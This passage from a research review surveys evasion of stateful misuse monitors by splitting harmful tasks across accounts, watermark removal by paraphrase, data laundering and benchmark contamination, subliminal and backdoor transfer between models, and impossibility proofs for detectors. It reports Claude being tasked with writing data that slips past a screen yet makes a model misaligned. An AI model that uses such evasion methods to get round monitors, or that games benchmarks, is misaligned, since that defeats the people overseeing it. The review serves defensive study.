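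Retries also let the attacker learn. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, a standard learning algorithm varied the wording, timing and type of account, learning only from whether each request passed or failed. Its attack success rate reached 99.4%, against a median of 47.2% for an attacker who kept to one approach. The provider gets no comparable feedback, because a block doesn't reveal whether the user was an attacker. The simulations assume that the monitor is in the same state for every attempt. A monitor that became stricter after each block would slow the attacker down, but only if it could link the attempts.

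### A test of ten policies

To test actual monitors, Sun and colleagues wrote synthetic programming tasks with harmful aims and ran them only on isolated machines. They kept tasks that two commercial models refused as a whole and that the attacker's own model could complete only after a commercial model had answered the separate parts. For 91 of these tasks, they had at least ten innocent requests for every part, 11,393 in total, each asking for code that passed the same tests as the code for the attacker's part. They also added many unrelated requests from real users.

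A policy could wrongly block at most 1% of the matching requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones. In the evaluation drawn from the 91 tasks, 97.6% of the attacks still succeeded against the best policy that stayed within both limits and didn't rely on perfect recognition. The table shows a separate test on 11 task families that were new to the defences, with one attempt per part. The researchers had set the thresholds on other tasks, and several policies exceeded the limits here.

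| Policy | Attacks that succeed | Matching requests blocked | Unrelated requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word patterns in the current request | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harm classifier on the current request | 99.0% | 0.32% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering and a judge model | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary and a judge model | 2.5% | 64.7% | 0.08% |
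| Judge model with descriptions of known tasks | 48.6% | 19.0% | 0% |
| Ledger of short written records | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ledger matched to known parts | 83.5% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Ledger with perfect recognition | 0% | 25.5% | 0% |

Every policy within the limits let at least 99% of the attacks succeed, and a second attempt raised this to 100%. Poor thresholds are only part of the reason. When the researchers chose new thresholds using these same tasks, which a real provider could not do, the best adjustable policy still let 96% of the attacks succeed while blocking 1% of the matching requests.

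The results for the judge models are nevertheless weak evidence about what a better monitor could do. The judge had only 2 billion parameters and received only the first 400 characters of each request. Almost all the innocent requests began with more background than that, so the judge did not receive the actual question. The version of TwinGate in the test originally processed only the first 64 tokens. A repaired version processed more, but still no threshold blocked attacks while staying within both limits.

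The ledger with perfect recognition is more informative because it has none of these faults. When it combined all users' requests, it stopped every attack but blocked a quarter of the innocent matching requests. Separate ledgers for each account blocked no innocent requests, but they also stopped no attacks because the attacker used a new account for each part.

Sun and colleagues rotated the attacker's role evenly among the matching requests, so attackers were indistinguishable from ordinary users by design. The experiment therefore does not test whether this holds in practice, where wording or timing might reveal an attacker.

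### When the assumptions fail

The most important assumption is that the provider cannot link the attacker's identities. A hypothetical monitor that knew who would combine the answers stopped every attack without wrongly blocking any requests, because it only had to refuse the last missing part.

Real attackers don't always hide their identities well. Brown and colleagues point to the espionage campaign in which Anthropic linked separate sessions and banned the accounts. The red-teamers who attacked the clustering monitor also reused material under new names. But providers can only report the campaigns they managed to link, so these cases don't show how many they missed.

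The limit also depends on how many ordinary users need the same parts. If nobody else needs one of them, the provider can block it without refusing any innocent requests. When Sun and colleagues kept only one innocent request for each attack request, the running summary held attack success to 40% within both limits, although five attempts raised it to 84%. Blocking one part can also stop several harmful tasks if they all need it. With 80% of the parts shared between tasks, stopping every harmful task meant blocking 13.4% of the innocent matching requests, down from 17.5%.

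The real frequency of this demand is unknown, because the researchers had models write the matching requests. In one of their simulations, such requests made up 0.061% of harmless traffic. At that share, blocking a quarter of them would affect only about one harmless request in 6,400, which a provider might accept to stop a serious attack. Sun and colleagues prefer to report the share of matching requests that are blocked, since an average over all traffic hides the burden on the people who make them. For these tasks, they would probably include many programmers and security staff.

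### What more information would cost

All stateful monitoring reduces users' privacy, because the provider has to keep records that it could otherwise delete. The clustering monitor stores suspicious conversations and shows several users' material to a judge model at once. TwinGate stores embeddings of every request, from which someone might reconstruct much of the text. A capability ledger contains far less detail, but an entry that lists a named person as having three of the four components of an attack could do serious harm if it leaked or was wrong. Deleting records after a month would reduce these risks, but a patient attacker could then wait a month between parts of the task.

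Checking identity documents would make it harder for one person to hold many accounts. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers might draw on the customer checks that banks already do. But an attacker could still recruit helpers or buy stolen identities. People without suitable documents would lose access, and others might stop asking about their health or legal problems if the provider knew their names. A privacy-preserving credential could prove that someone holds only one account without revealing who they are, but the provider would still have a long history for each person, and its contents might identify them.

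Weaker identifiers include payment cards, device fingerprints and IP addresses, which Isak and Dressman propose to study because they are harder to vary between accounts than user names. These identifiers can also group unrelated people together. If 100 people share an IP address and each has a 1% chance of asking for any given part of a three-part task, there is about a 25% chance that the combined record of their requests will contain all three parts. Device fingerprints also let a provider track people who have chosen not to log in.

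**A fee, deposit or waiting period** makes each new account harder to get. In the example with four parts and up to five attempts each, an attacker who uses a new account for every attempt needs about eight accounts on average, which comes to roughly $155 at $20 each. This might deter a bored teenager, but not a criminal group or a state. For students in many countries, $20 is also a lot of money. Payment usually reveals an identity, so it reduces privacy in some of the same ways as verification. A limit on attempts by new accounts avoids the fee but frustrates new users with legitimate work.

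A provider could use **scoped access**, which reserves risky capabilities for people with an approved purpose, such as testing a particular company's systems. The provider could then be much stricter with everyone else, because ordinary professionals would have separate access from anonymous attackers. But those professionals would have to disclose their employer or project, and the provider would have to decide whose purposes count. Large companies would probably get approval easily, while independent researchers and those at small or poor institutions might not. Approved accounts would also become attractive to thieves.

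A provider could run an agent only inside its own environment, so that an attacker can't take away the code or results it produces. The provider could also restrict the agent to systems that the user has proved they own, and watch what its actions do, which would supply evidence that the requests alone lack. These controls don't work for explanations, which the user can read and copy. They also require companies to put their code and data on the provider's machines, and prevent people from using the tools offline or adapting them freely.

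**Sharing between providers.** Perfect records at one company don't help much if the attacker gets half the parts from a competitor. Isak and Dressman expect that sending each part to the model least likely to refuse it would make attacks stronger. Providers could share account flags, payment identifiers or descriptions of suspicious requests. But several companies would then learn about a person who had dealt with only one of them, and one mistaken flag could exclude that person from all their services. Scrambling the identifiers would hide names from a casual reader, but the companies would still need to match them. People would need a way to discover and challenge flags, and attackers could use it to learn what had given them away. Attackers could still get some of the parts from an open model on a private computer, which leaves no record to share.

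## Can training data be traced after it has been rewritten?

Data attribution means working out whether a model was trained on a particular text, or which training examples caused a behaviour. An author who suspects that a developer trained a model on their novel usually has only the novel and the finished model to compare. If the developer paraphrased the novel first, its original sentences aren't in the training set. The developer has all the data, but when a model starts giving harmful answers, any of a million training examples might be responsible.

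### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Membership inference, which tests whether a model predicts a text unusually well, usually relies on the loss. For a text *x* of *n* tokens,

*L*(*x*) = −(1/*n*) Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens),

which is low when the model gives each token a high probability. Simple prose has a low loss in almost any model, so one refinement, which *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes, subtracts the loss of a second, reference model. Suppose the suspect model has a loss of 1.9 on a chapter and the reference model has a loss of 2.5. The difference is −0.6. If it is close to zero for similar chapters that neither model has seen, the suspect model has probably trained on this one.

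Other tests look for different traces of memorisation. *Win-k* (2025) describes one that compares the model's loss on a text with its loss on the same text in lower case. A large gap suggests that the model has memorised the text's capitalisation. The test in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) needs only the model's outputs. It gives the model the start of a text, collects several continuations and measures how closely their wording matches the rest of the original.

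All these tests depend on exact wording, so they degrade sharply after paraphrasing. A paraphrase may keep names, numbers and a few unusual phrases, which still lower the loss a little. A translation replaces nearly every token, so any remaining signal must come from what the model can transfer between languages. A summary keeps the main points, which the model could also have learned from reviews or an encyclopedia. In distillation, one model trains on another's outputs, which may not include a single sentence of the original.

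Some researchers have therefore proposed a looser definition, under which a text counts as a member if the training set contains something close to it in meaning. A novel would then count if the training set contained a paraphrase of it, but a news report might also count because another reporter had covered the same event independently. Copyright law also generally protects expression and not ideas, so a match in meaning may not help the copyright owner. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that membership tests remain unreliable under this definition. Someone who controls the training set, such as a developer accused of laundering data, can add texts that make a test give the wrong answer about a chosen document. The paper's attack pushed existing tests well below chance. The paper also proves a trade-off between a test's accuracy and its resistance to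 such tampering.

Membership tests can also fail on text that hasn't been rewritten. A common experiment compares texts from before a model's training cut-off with texts from after it, but these also differ in their subjects and dates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *CheckMIABench* that "blind" methods, which never consult the model, can beat published tests on such data. A newspaper that compared its old articles with its new ones could find a difference even if the model had trained on neither. Their benchmark instead compares data used before and after a fixed point in training, which come from the same distribution. It uses open models with public training data and saved intermediate versions.

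### Planted markers

An owner can avoid the comparison problem by planting a marker before publication. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, inserts one in a document and keeps the rest secret. If a model has never trained on the document, the planted string has a one in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss of the set, whatever the model or the subject. The publisher therefore knows the false positive rate in advance, which isn't possible with an ordinary membership test.

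A random string has no meaning, so paraphrasing a text or cleaning a web page before training can remove it without changing the meaning of the text. The string may also have to appear many times before a model memorises it, and this repetition makes it easier to find and remove.

Mapmakers have sometimes added an invented street to their maps, which would appear on a rival's map only if the rival had copied theirs. An invented fact like this carries meaning, so it can survive a paraphrase, a translation and perhaps a summary. But it also puts a false statement in the publication, which is unacceptable in a medical textbook and awkward almost anywhere else.

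### Reworded test questions

Developers also have to trace rewritten data in their own training sets. If a benchmark's questions are in the training data, a high score may show only that the model has memorised them. The usual check searches for runs of words that the training data shares with the test, 13 in a row for example. Consider this question:

*A train travels 60 kilometres in 45 minutes. What is its average speed in kilometres per hour?*

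A reworded version might be:

*If a train needs three quarters of an hour to cover 60 kilometres, how fast does it go on average?*

The two versions share no run of more than two words, so the second passes the check. But training on it still gives a model practice on the same problem with the same answer.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on paraphrased and translated benchmark questions that passed the usual checks. Its scores on those benchmarks rivalled those of GPT-4, a far more capable model. They also found that 8% to 18% of the questions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, overlapped with material in two large public training sets. Deliberate laundering could therefore greatly inflate a model's scores, though such overlap can also arise without anyone intending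 to cheat.

Embeddings can find some reworded questions but need a suitable similarity threshold, and two different questions about trains may have more similar embeddings than a question and its translation. Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings to find the most similar training examples, then used a strong language model to check whether each was a rewording of the question. This takes much more computing power than searching for shared words, so word search remains attractive for a training set of trillions of tokens. The makers of some newer benchmarks avoid the problem by keeping their questions private or writing new ones after a model has been trained.

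### Finding the examples behind a behaviour

Influence estimates address the developer's problem. They start from an example's gradient, a list of numbers describing how training on that example would change each of the model's weights. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also pushes the model to fit the other.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and a harmful answer has the gradient (2, 1). The dot product of this with a training example's gradient of (1, 1) is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so training on that example makes the harmful answer more likely. For an example with the gradient (1, −2), the dot product is 0, so training on it has, to a first approximation, no effect on the answer.

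The classic version, the influence function, also corrects for how the gradients themselves change as the weights change. It calculates

*g*(test) · *H*⁻¹ *g*(train),

where *H* is a table of these rates of change. For a model with a billion weights, *H* would have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers use approximations or leave it out.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) leave it out and compress the gradients from the last four blocks of the network. This let them process 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips. They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code also makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For two such models, they compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs with the gradients of the model's harmful answers. In random pairs of one insecure and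 one secure program, the insecure program's gradient was more similar to those of the harmful answers 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model, where chance would give 50%.

The programs contain none of the harmful advice, so a search for similar wording or meaning would find little. But both models had already been trained on the insecure programs and not on the secure ones, which may itself have affected the gradients and contributed to the gap.

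In a more practical test of the method, Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of a public training set whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. For models trained on the rest, the success rate of an attack that appends an optimised string to a harmful request fell by up to 22%. Filtering by gradient similarity worked better than having a language model judge the content of each example.

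Paraphrasing affects influence estimates differently from membership tests. If a developer trains on a paraphrase, the paraphrase is the example that caused the behaviour, and a good estimate should identify it. Tracing the paraphrase to the author's original then requires a record of its source. An outside auditor could calculate the gradient of the original instead, but different words produce a different gradient, and the experiments with secure and insecure programs don't show how different. The auditor would also need the model's weights, which companies with closed models rarely share.

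### Watermarks that a student inherits

A watermark in a model's outputs can also help show whether another model was trained on them. Many AI companies forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. Sander and colleagues (2024) found that a student model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark, a property they call radioactivity. A green-list watermark favours the same tokens each time they follow a given token, and the student learns this preference as if it were ordinary usage. The company can then have the student write new text and count the green tokens in it, as it would for any other text.

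Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether rewriting removes these traces. A watermarked teacher wrote 200,000 questions and answers, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on them. The researchers tried three ways of removing the watermark:

- In plain paraphrasing, Dipper rewrites the training data before the student trains on it.
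- In targeted paraphrasing, the attacker first trains a student on the original data and finds which tokens it now favours after each common word. Dipper then rewrites the data while avoiding those tokens.
- In neutralisation, the attacker keeps the student that trained on the original data and lowers the scores of the favoured tokens whenever it writes.

The *p*-value in the table is the probability that unmarked text would, by chance, score at least as high as the student's text. Fixed-list versions of the watermark favour the same tokens everywhere.

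| Watermark | Tokens tested | No removal | Plain paraphrase | Targeted paraphrase | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, fixed | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| Green list, one preceding token | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| Green list, two preceding tokens | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text, fixed | 3,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
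| SynthID-Text, one preceding token | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |

Even after the training text has been plainly paraphrased, the company can still find clear evidence of the two strongest green-list watermarks, because it can generate as much text as it needs from the student model trained on it.

Pan and colleagues conclude that both targeted paraphrasing and neutralisation thoroughly remove the watermark, but their figures support this only for targeted paraphrasing. For the green list with one preceding token, the *p*-value after neutralisation was 0.099 with 10,000 tokens, 0.034 with 20,000 and 0.012 with 30,000. These values correspond to scores of about 1.3, 1.8 and 2.2 standard deviations. The scores grow with the square root of the length, as they would if a weak watermark remained. At that rate, 300,000 tokens would give a score of about 7, which is overwhelming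 evidence of a watermark. Neutralisation is still more attractive to an attacker, because the student model performs about as well on standard tests as one with its watermark intact.

The choice of watermark matters even more. When the green list depended on three preceding tokens, a million tokens of the student's text contained no detectable trace of it, although nobody had tried to remove it. SynthID-Text left no trace with only two preceding tokens. Any particular longer context is rarer, so the student sees it too seldom to learn which tokens the watermark favours. Dathathri and colleagues used four preceding tokens in their experiments with SynthID-Text, so that version would probably be useless for tracing distillation. A provider therefore has to choose between a watermark whose rules are hard to learn from the model's outputs and one that a student will pick up.

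### Copied embedding services

Some companies sell embeddings: a customer sends a sentence and receives a list of numbers that represents it. An attacker can collect many sentences and their embeddings, train a model on them to imitate the service, and sell the copy.

An earlier watermark called WARDEN changes a sentence's embedding when the sentence contains certain secret trigger words. In *WET*, Shetty, Xu and Lau (2024) weakened it by paraphrasing each sentence several times, requesting an embedding for each version, and training a copy of the embedding model on the average of those embeddings. Some of the paraphrases lack the trigger words, so averaging dilutes the watermark.

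The WET watermark changes every embedding, whatever words the sentence contains. The company multiplies the original embedding *e* by a secret table of numbers *T* and scales the result to length 1. The watermark survives averaging because the multiplication is linear, so the average of the transformed embeddings equals the transformation of an average of the originals.

For example, let *T* turn (*a*, *b*) into (2*a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*). Suppose two paraphrases have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Before scaling, the service turns them into (2.2, 2.0) and (2.0, 2.2), whose average is (2.1, 2.1). Reversing *T* gives (0.7, 0.7), which is the average of the two original embeddings. Scaling the transformed embeddings to length 1 doesn't change the direction of their average, because they have the same length. In general the lengths differ, and reversing *T* gives a weighted average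 of the originals.

To check a suspect service, the company sends it a sentence, reverses *T* on the embedding it gets back, and compares the result with its own original embedding of the sentence. In the example, the cosine similarity for the first paraphrase is 0.99.

The table shows how well each watermark could be verified, as AUROC, before and after GPT-3.5 paraphrased the attacker's sentences.

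| Dataset | WARDEN, no paraphrase | WARDEN, paraphrased | WET, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron (emails) | 97.4% | 68.9% | 100% |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 86.8% | 75.9% | 100% |
| MIND (news) | 98.1% | 79.4% | 100% |
| AG News | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AG News has much longer texts, so paraphrases of them are more likely to introduce new trigger words. The comparison slightly favours WET because its innocent embeddings were made with a different secret table, whereas WARDEN's had no watermark. Embeddings made with a different table are easy to distinguish from the company's own, but an honest competitor would not produce them.

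WET withstands paraphrase mainly because the service applies the mark after the attacker has paraphrased the input. An attacker could instead change the embeddings after receiving them. For instance, applying the same secret rotation to all of them preserves every similarity between them, so the copy remains useful, but reversing *T* no longer recovers the originals. Another weakness, which Shetty and colleagues acknowledge, is that an attacker who works out one row of *T* has the whole table, because each row is the previous row shifted by one place.

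### A signature made of true facts

SemTrace marks a document's content without adding anything false. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (*SEMTRACE*, August 2026) designed it for a publisher who wants to know whether a language model read a particular copy, and tested it on peer reviews of research papers.

For each paper, the program selects 24 facts that the paper supports and arranges them in 12 pairs. One pair might contain the size of a dataset and the number of training runs, either of which a reviewer could reasonably mention. A secret 12-bit code picks one fact from each pair. The PDF contains an invisible instruction for any model that reviews the paper to mention the 12 chosen facts without changing its opinion of the paper.

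The detector is a small model trained to judge whether one passage implies another. For each pair, it checks which of the two facts the review implies, and skips the pair if the evidence is missing or unclear. The score is the number of remaining pairs that match the code minus the number that don't. If ten pairs remain and nine match, the review scores 9 − 1 = 8. If fewer than eight remain, the detector gives the review a fixed score of −13, lower than any other review can get.

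| Papers | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, plain paraphrase | Detected, unaltered | Detected, plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023 | 1.000 | 0.880 | 100% | 68% |
| ICLR 2024 | 0.990 | 0.960 | 98% | 92% |

None of the control reviews triggered a false alarm in these tests. When the paraphraser was told that there might be a watermark, but not what kind, detection was at least 94%. An attacker who suspected a factual signature might still evade SemTrace by telling the paraphraser to drop incidental details or replace them with others from the paper.

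When a fact survived a paraphrase, the detector could nearly always tell which member of the pair it was, so paraphrasing made the text harder to trace mostly by dropping facts. A short summary would drop many more. A translation might keep them, but the detector would have to work in that language or translate the review back.

The code itself also seems to have contributed little. For the ICML papers, reviews of marked copies had an average of 10.76 readable pairs, all of which matched. On average, these reviews scored 23.76 higher than the control reviews, which is exactly 10.76 + 13. Every control review must therefore have received the fixed score for having too few readable pairs. The detector separated the two groups by whether they mentioned enough of the selected facts, not by which member of each pair they mentioned. The test is good evidence that SemTrace can distinguish marked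 copies from unmarked ones, but not that it can distinguish between two differently marked copies. The sample also seems small, since every detection rate is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 reviews.

Marking each document takes a lot of work. The program extracts candidate facts with supporting quotations, checks each against the source and removes any that might sway the reviewer. It also generates eight reviews of the unmarked paper to find out which facts reviewers mention anyway. The publisher must then distribute the marked file and keep the fact pairs and the code for as long as it might want to run the test. This may be feasible for a conference, but less so for a newspaper that publishes hundreds of articles a day.

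SemTrace also has a narrower use than detecting whether a developer trained on a document. It works only if a model reads the hidden instruction and follows it while writing. A model trained on the paper would have learned from both facts in each pair, so it would probably show little preference for the chosen one. Developers try to make models ignore instructions hidden in documents, and progress would weaken the signature. Copying only the visible text removes it altogether.

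### When the form carries the message

A developer may also check the meaning of training data, find nothing wrong, and still train a model that learns something from the data's form.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned the trait, then trained a student, another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student in this way, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations.

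In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found the same effect in paraphrases. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model rejected any paraphrase that wasn't faithful, and a keyword filter removed any that hinted at the animal. They then trained GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases by a model with no favourite animal. The preference was 19.1 points higher for dolphins and 11.1 points higher for eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves were below 3 points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

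The meaning of the sentences seemed to make no difference. When a teacher that loved dolphins paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by an ordinary model had no significant effect, so the mention of dolphins alone doesn't explain the rise. No humans checked the paraphrases, so slight differences in meaning may remain, but a different judge model rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that had passed the first judge.

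The signal seems to lie in small choices of wording. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that earlier work traced it to rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and that hiding those positions during training removed most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the result for paraphrases, using Llama-3.1-8B and a preference for tigers. It found that the student had learned a single direction in its internal states, which was enough to produce the preference.

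It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In their tests on open models, the effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained every weight. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a conversation. In one test, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt from its training and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. These results make subliminal learning look too fragile to be a reliable attack. But Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public, so it isn't clear whether the same limits apply there.

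The effect is most reliable when the teacher and student come from the same base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites some transfer between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects. Within one model family, a teacher can pass on more than preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), unrelated data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, and a backdoor passed from teacher to student. The students never did as well as their teachers.

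Developers who screen training data by its content therefore need other checks. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic had a Claude model write training data that would pass a screen similar to the company's own but still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough attempts. The data mostly taught the behaviour through fiction and role-play, which the screen classified as harmless. A reader could see this in the data, so it was not subliminal learning. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) finds that training on examples that are appropriate in their original context can also make a model misbehave.

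Removing the visibly harmful parts of a dataset may not be enough either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that agents remained misaligned after researchers filtered the harmful actions from their training data. A screen that predicts what a model will learn may work better than one that only judges what each example contains. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested this on a public dataset that had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, and forecasts of misalignment helped identify harmful rows the filter had missed.

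Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated each dataset and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. This avoids having to find a trace in the data, but it depends on an accurate record because paraphrasing can hide which model wrote a text.

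## What do the impossibility proofs rule out?

The failures described so far come from experiments, which can only show that a particular defence failed against a particular attack. Some researchers have tried to prove that no defence of a certain kind can succeed. Their proofs concern detectors of machine-generated text, watermarks and filters, and each relies on assumptions that a real system may or may not meet.

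### A ceiling on detecting machine text

Without a watermark, a detector has to rely on differences between human and machine writing. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that the size of these differences limits how accurate any such detector can be. They measure it by the total variation distance, or TV. Each possible text has one probability of being written by a person and another of being written by the model. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between these two probabilities over all possible texts. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

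Suppose that all texts fall into three kinds and that nothing else about them helps a detector:

| Kind of text | Human writers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Quirky | 50% | 30% |
| Ordinary | 30% | 30% |
| Polished | 20% | 40% |

Here TV is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. A detector that flags polished texts catches 40% of the machine texts and wrongly flags 20% of the human ones. The gap between these rates equals TV, and no other rule produces a wider one. In general,

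TPR ≤ FPR + TV,

where TPR and FPR are the detector's true and false positive rates. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR, so this limit on the curve also limits the area:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. An ideal detector for the three kinds of text reaches only 0.63, because many pairs of sources fall short of the formula's maximum. The limit is stricter at a low false positive rate. If the detector may wrongly flag 1% of human texts, it can catch at most 21% of the machine texts. Catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

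The inequality holds for any two sources of text, so the dispute is about how far apart human and machine writing are. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models imitate people more closely. To support this, they estimated the distance between web pages and the output of four versions of GPT-2, and found that it fell as the models grew. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only sequences of groups, which hides most differences in wording. GPT-2 also only continues a text, whereas developers train chatbots to answer in a particular manner, which may make their writing less like typical human prose.

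*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested a detector called Fast-DetectGPT on 100 human and 100 machine texts. The detector's AUROC was 0.95, and 0.96 after a paraphrase attack on the machine texts. By the formula, an AUROC of 0.95 requires a TV of at least 0.68, so the ceiling did not prevent accurate detection, at least on that collection.

### More text from the same source

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accept the inequality but object to applying it to a single text. Someone who suspects that a program runs a social media account can collect many of the account's posts. If the posts are independent and the distributions of human and machine posts differ at all, the distance between a human collection and a machine collection approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of posts needed is on the order of 1/TV²,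 where TV is the distance for single posts, so halving TV requires about four times as many.

With the three kinds of text above, an ideal detector's AUROC rises from 0.63 for one text to about 0.96 for 25 independent texts. At a 1% false positive rate, it would catch about 60% of machine sources from 25 texts each and 90% from 50.

In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. If the scores followed bell curves, a second independent text would raise the AUROC to only about 81%, so part of the gain may come from how the researchers built the pairs. When they paraphrased the machine texts with Parrot, detection fell by about 15% but still improved as the texts got longer.

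Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, argues that the two papers don't contradict each other, because one describes a fixed amount of evidence and the other describes what happens as evidence accumulates. Extra text can't make the best possible detector worse. But it reduces the error to zero only under further assumptions, such as independence, and the sentences of one essay are far from independent. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent sentences, but dependence increases the amount of text needed, so their reply is little help to a teacher with one short essay.

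Schnell also points out that there is no single distribution of human writing. In a 2023 test he describes, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the average fell to 11.6%. Yet other researchers built detectors for one standardised exam that were almost perfect and showed no such bias. A detector for general use has to handle the worst case, which is telling a person with a plain, regular style apart from a model instructed to write like that person. A high AUROC on a benchmark gives little information about how close those two sources are.

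None of this rules out watermarks. A watermark makes a model's output unusual to anyone who holds the key, so the distance can be close to 1 even if the text reads exactly like human writing. An impossibility proof for watermarks therefore has to show that an attacker can remove this difference.

### Walking away from a watermark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, give such a proof. Their attacker needs a judge that can rate how well a text answers the prompt, and a source of small edits, at least some of which preserve quality. The attack then goes as follows:

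1. Start from the watermarked text.
2. Make a small random edit, such as replacing a phrase.
3. Keep the edit if the judge rates the new text at least as highly, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat until the text no longer depends on where it started.

The last step defeats the watermark because the detector has a low false positive rate. If that rate is 1%, a detector with a randomly chosen key flags text unconnected with the key only 1% of the time. Once the text no longer depends on where the walk started, it has no connection with the key, so the detector misses it 99% of the time. The attacker needs neither the key nor knowledge of how the watermark works.

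How long this takes depends on the text. If an essay has 100 places that could each hold any of ten equally good phrases, and each step redraws the phrase at one random place, about 37% of the places are untouched after 100 steps and fewer than 1% after 500. In real essays, the phrases depend more on one another. A walk that turned an essay in favour of a policy into one against it by small edits would have to pass through essays that contradict themselves, which a good judge would reject. The proof assumes that the edits connect the good texts to one another and that the walk spreads among them reasonably fast.

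The theorem covers an attacker who has to preserve a text's quality but not its meaning, such as a student who needs only the grade. For semantic watermarks, the proof depends on this freedom to change the meaning. If the secret key had helped to choose the meaning and the attacker had to keep it, every text within reach might carry the mark. The theorem therefore doesn't cover someone who has to pass on the contents of a report when the mark lies in those contents. It also doesn't cover watermarks that are claimed only to survive a specified set of edits. If a prompt has just one good answer, the attacker's walk can't reach another, but that answer also leaves no room for a watermark.

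Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on news text from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The average score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list watermark and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram, far below the usual detection threshold of 4. GPT-4 compared the successfully attacked texts with the originals and rated the originals better by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### How far the walk gets

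In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both of the attacker's tools. To see whether the walk removes all trace of its starting text, they took two answers to the same prompt, edited one many times, and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. Random guessing would be right half the time. Llama-3.1-70B was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models resolved the rest. The longest walks changed single words 1,000 times or rewrote the whole document 100 times.

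So the walks had not mixed in the way the proof requires. This is weaker evidence that the watermarks survived, because an edited essay can lose the words the watermark favours and still be identifiable by its thesis and examples.

The judges were also unreliable. People gave 795 ratings comparing edited texts with the originals, and the best automatic judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, matched these ratings with an F1 score of 77.4%. Large commercial models were too expensive to guide the full attacks, so Harel-Canada and colleagues used a smaller model with an F1 score of 69.8%. According to the human ratings, about a third of the edited texts that the smaller model approved were worse than the originals.

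On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time. The figure fell to 10.5% when people checked whether the text had kept its quality. These averages cover several ways of editing, from swapping single words to rewriting whole documents, and a real attacker would choose whichever worked best.

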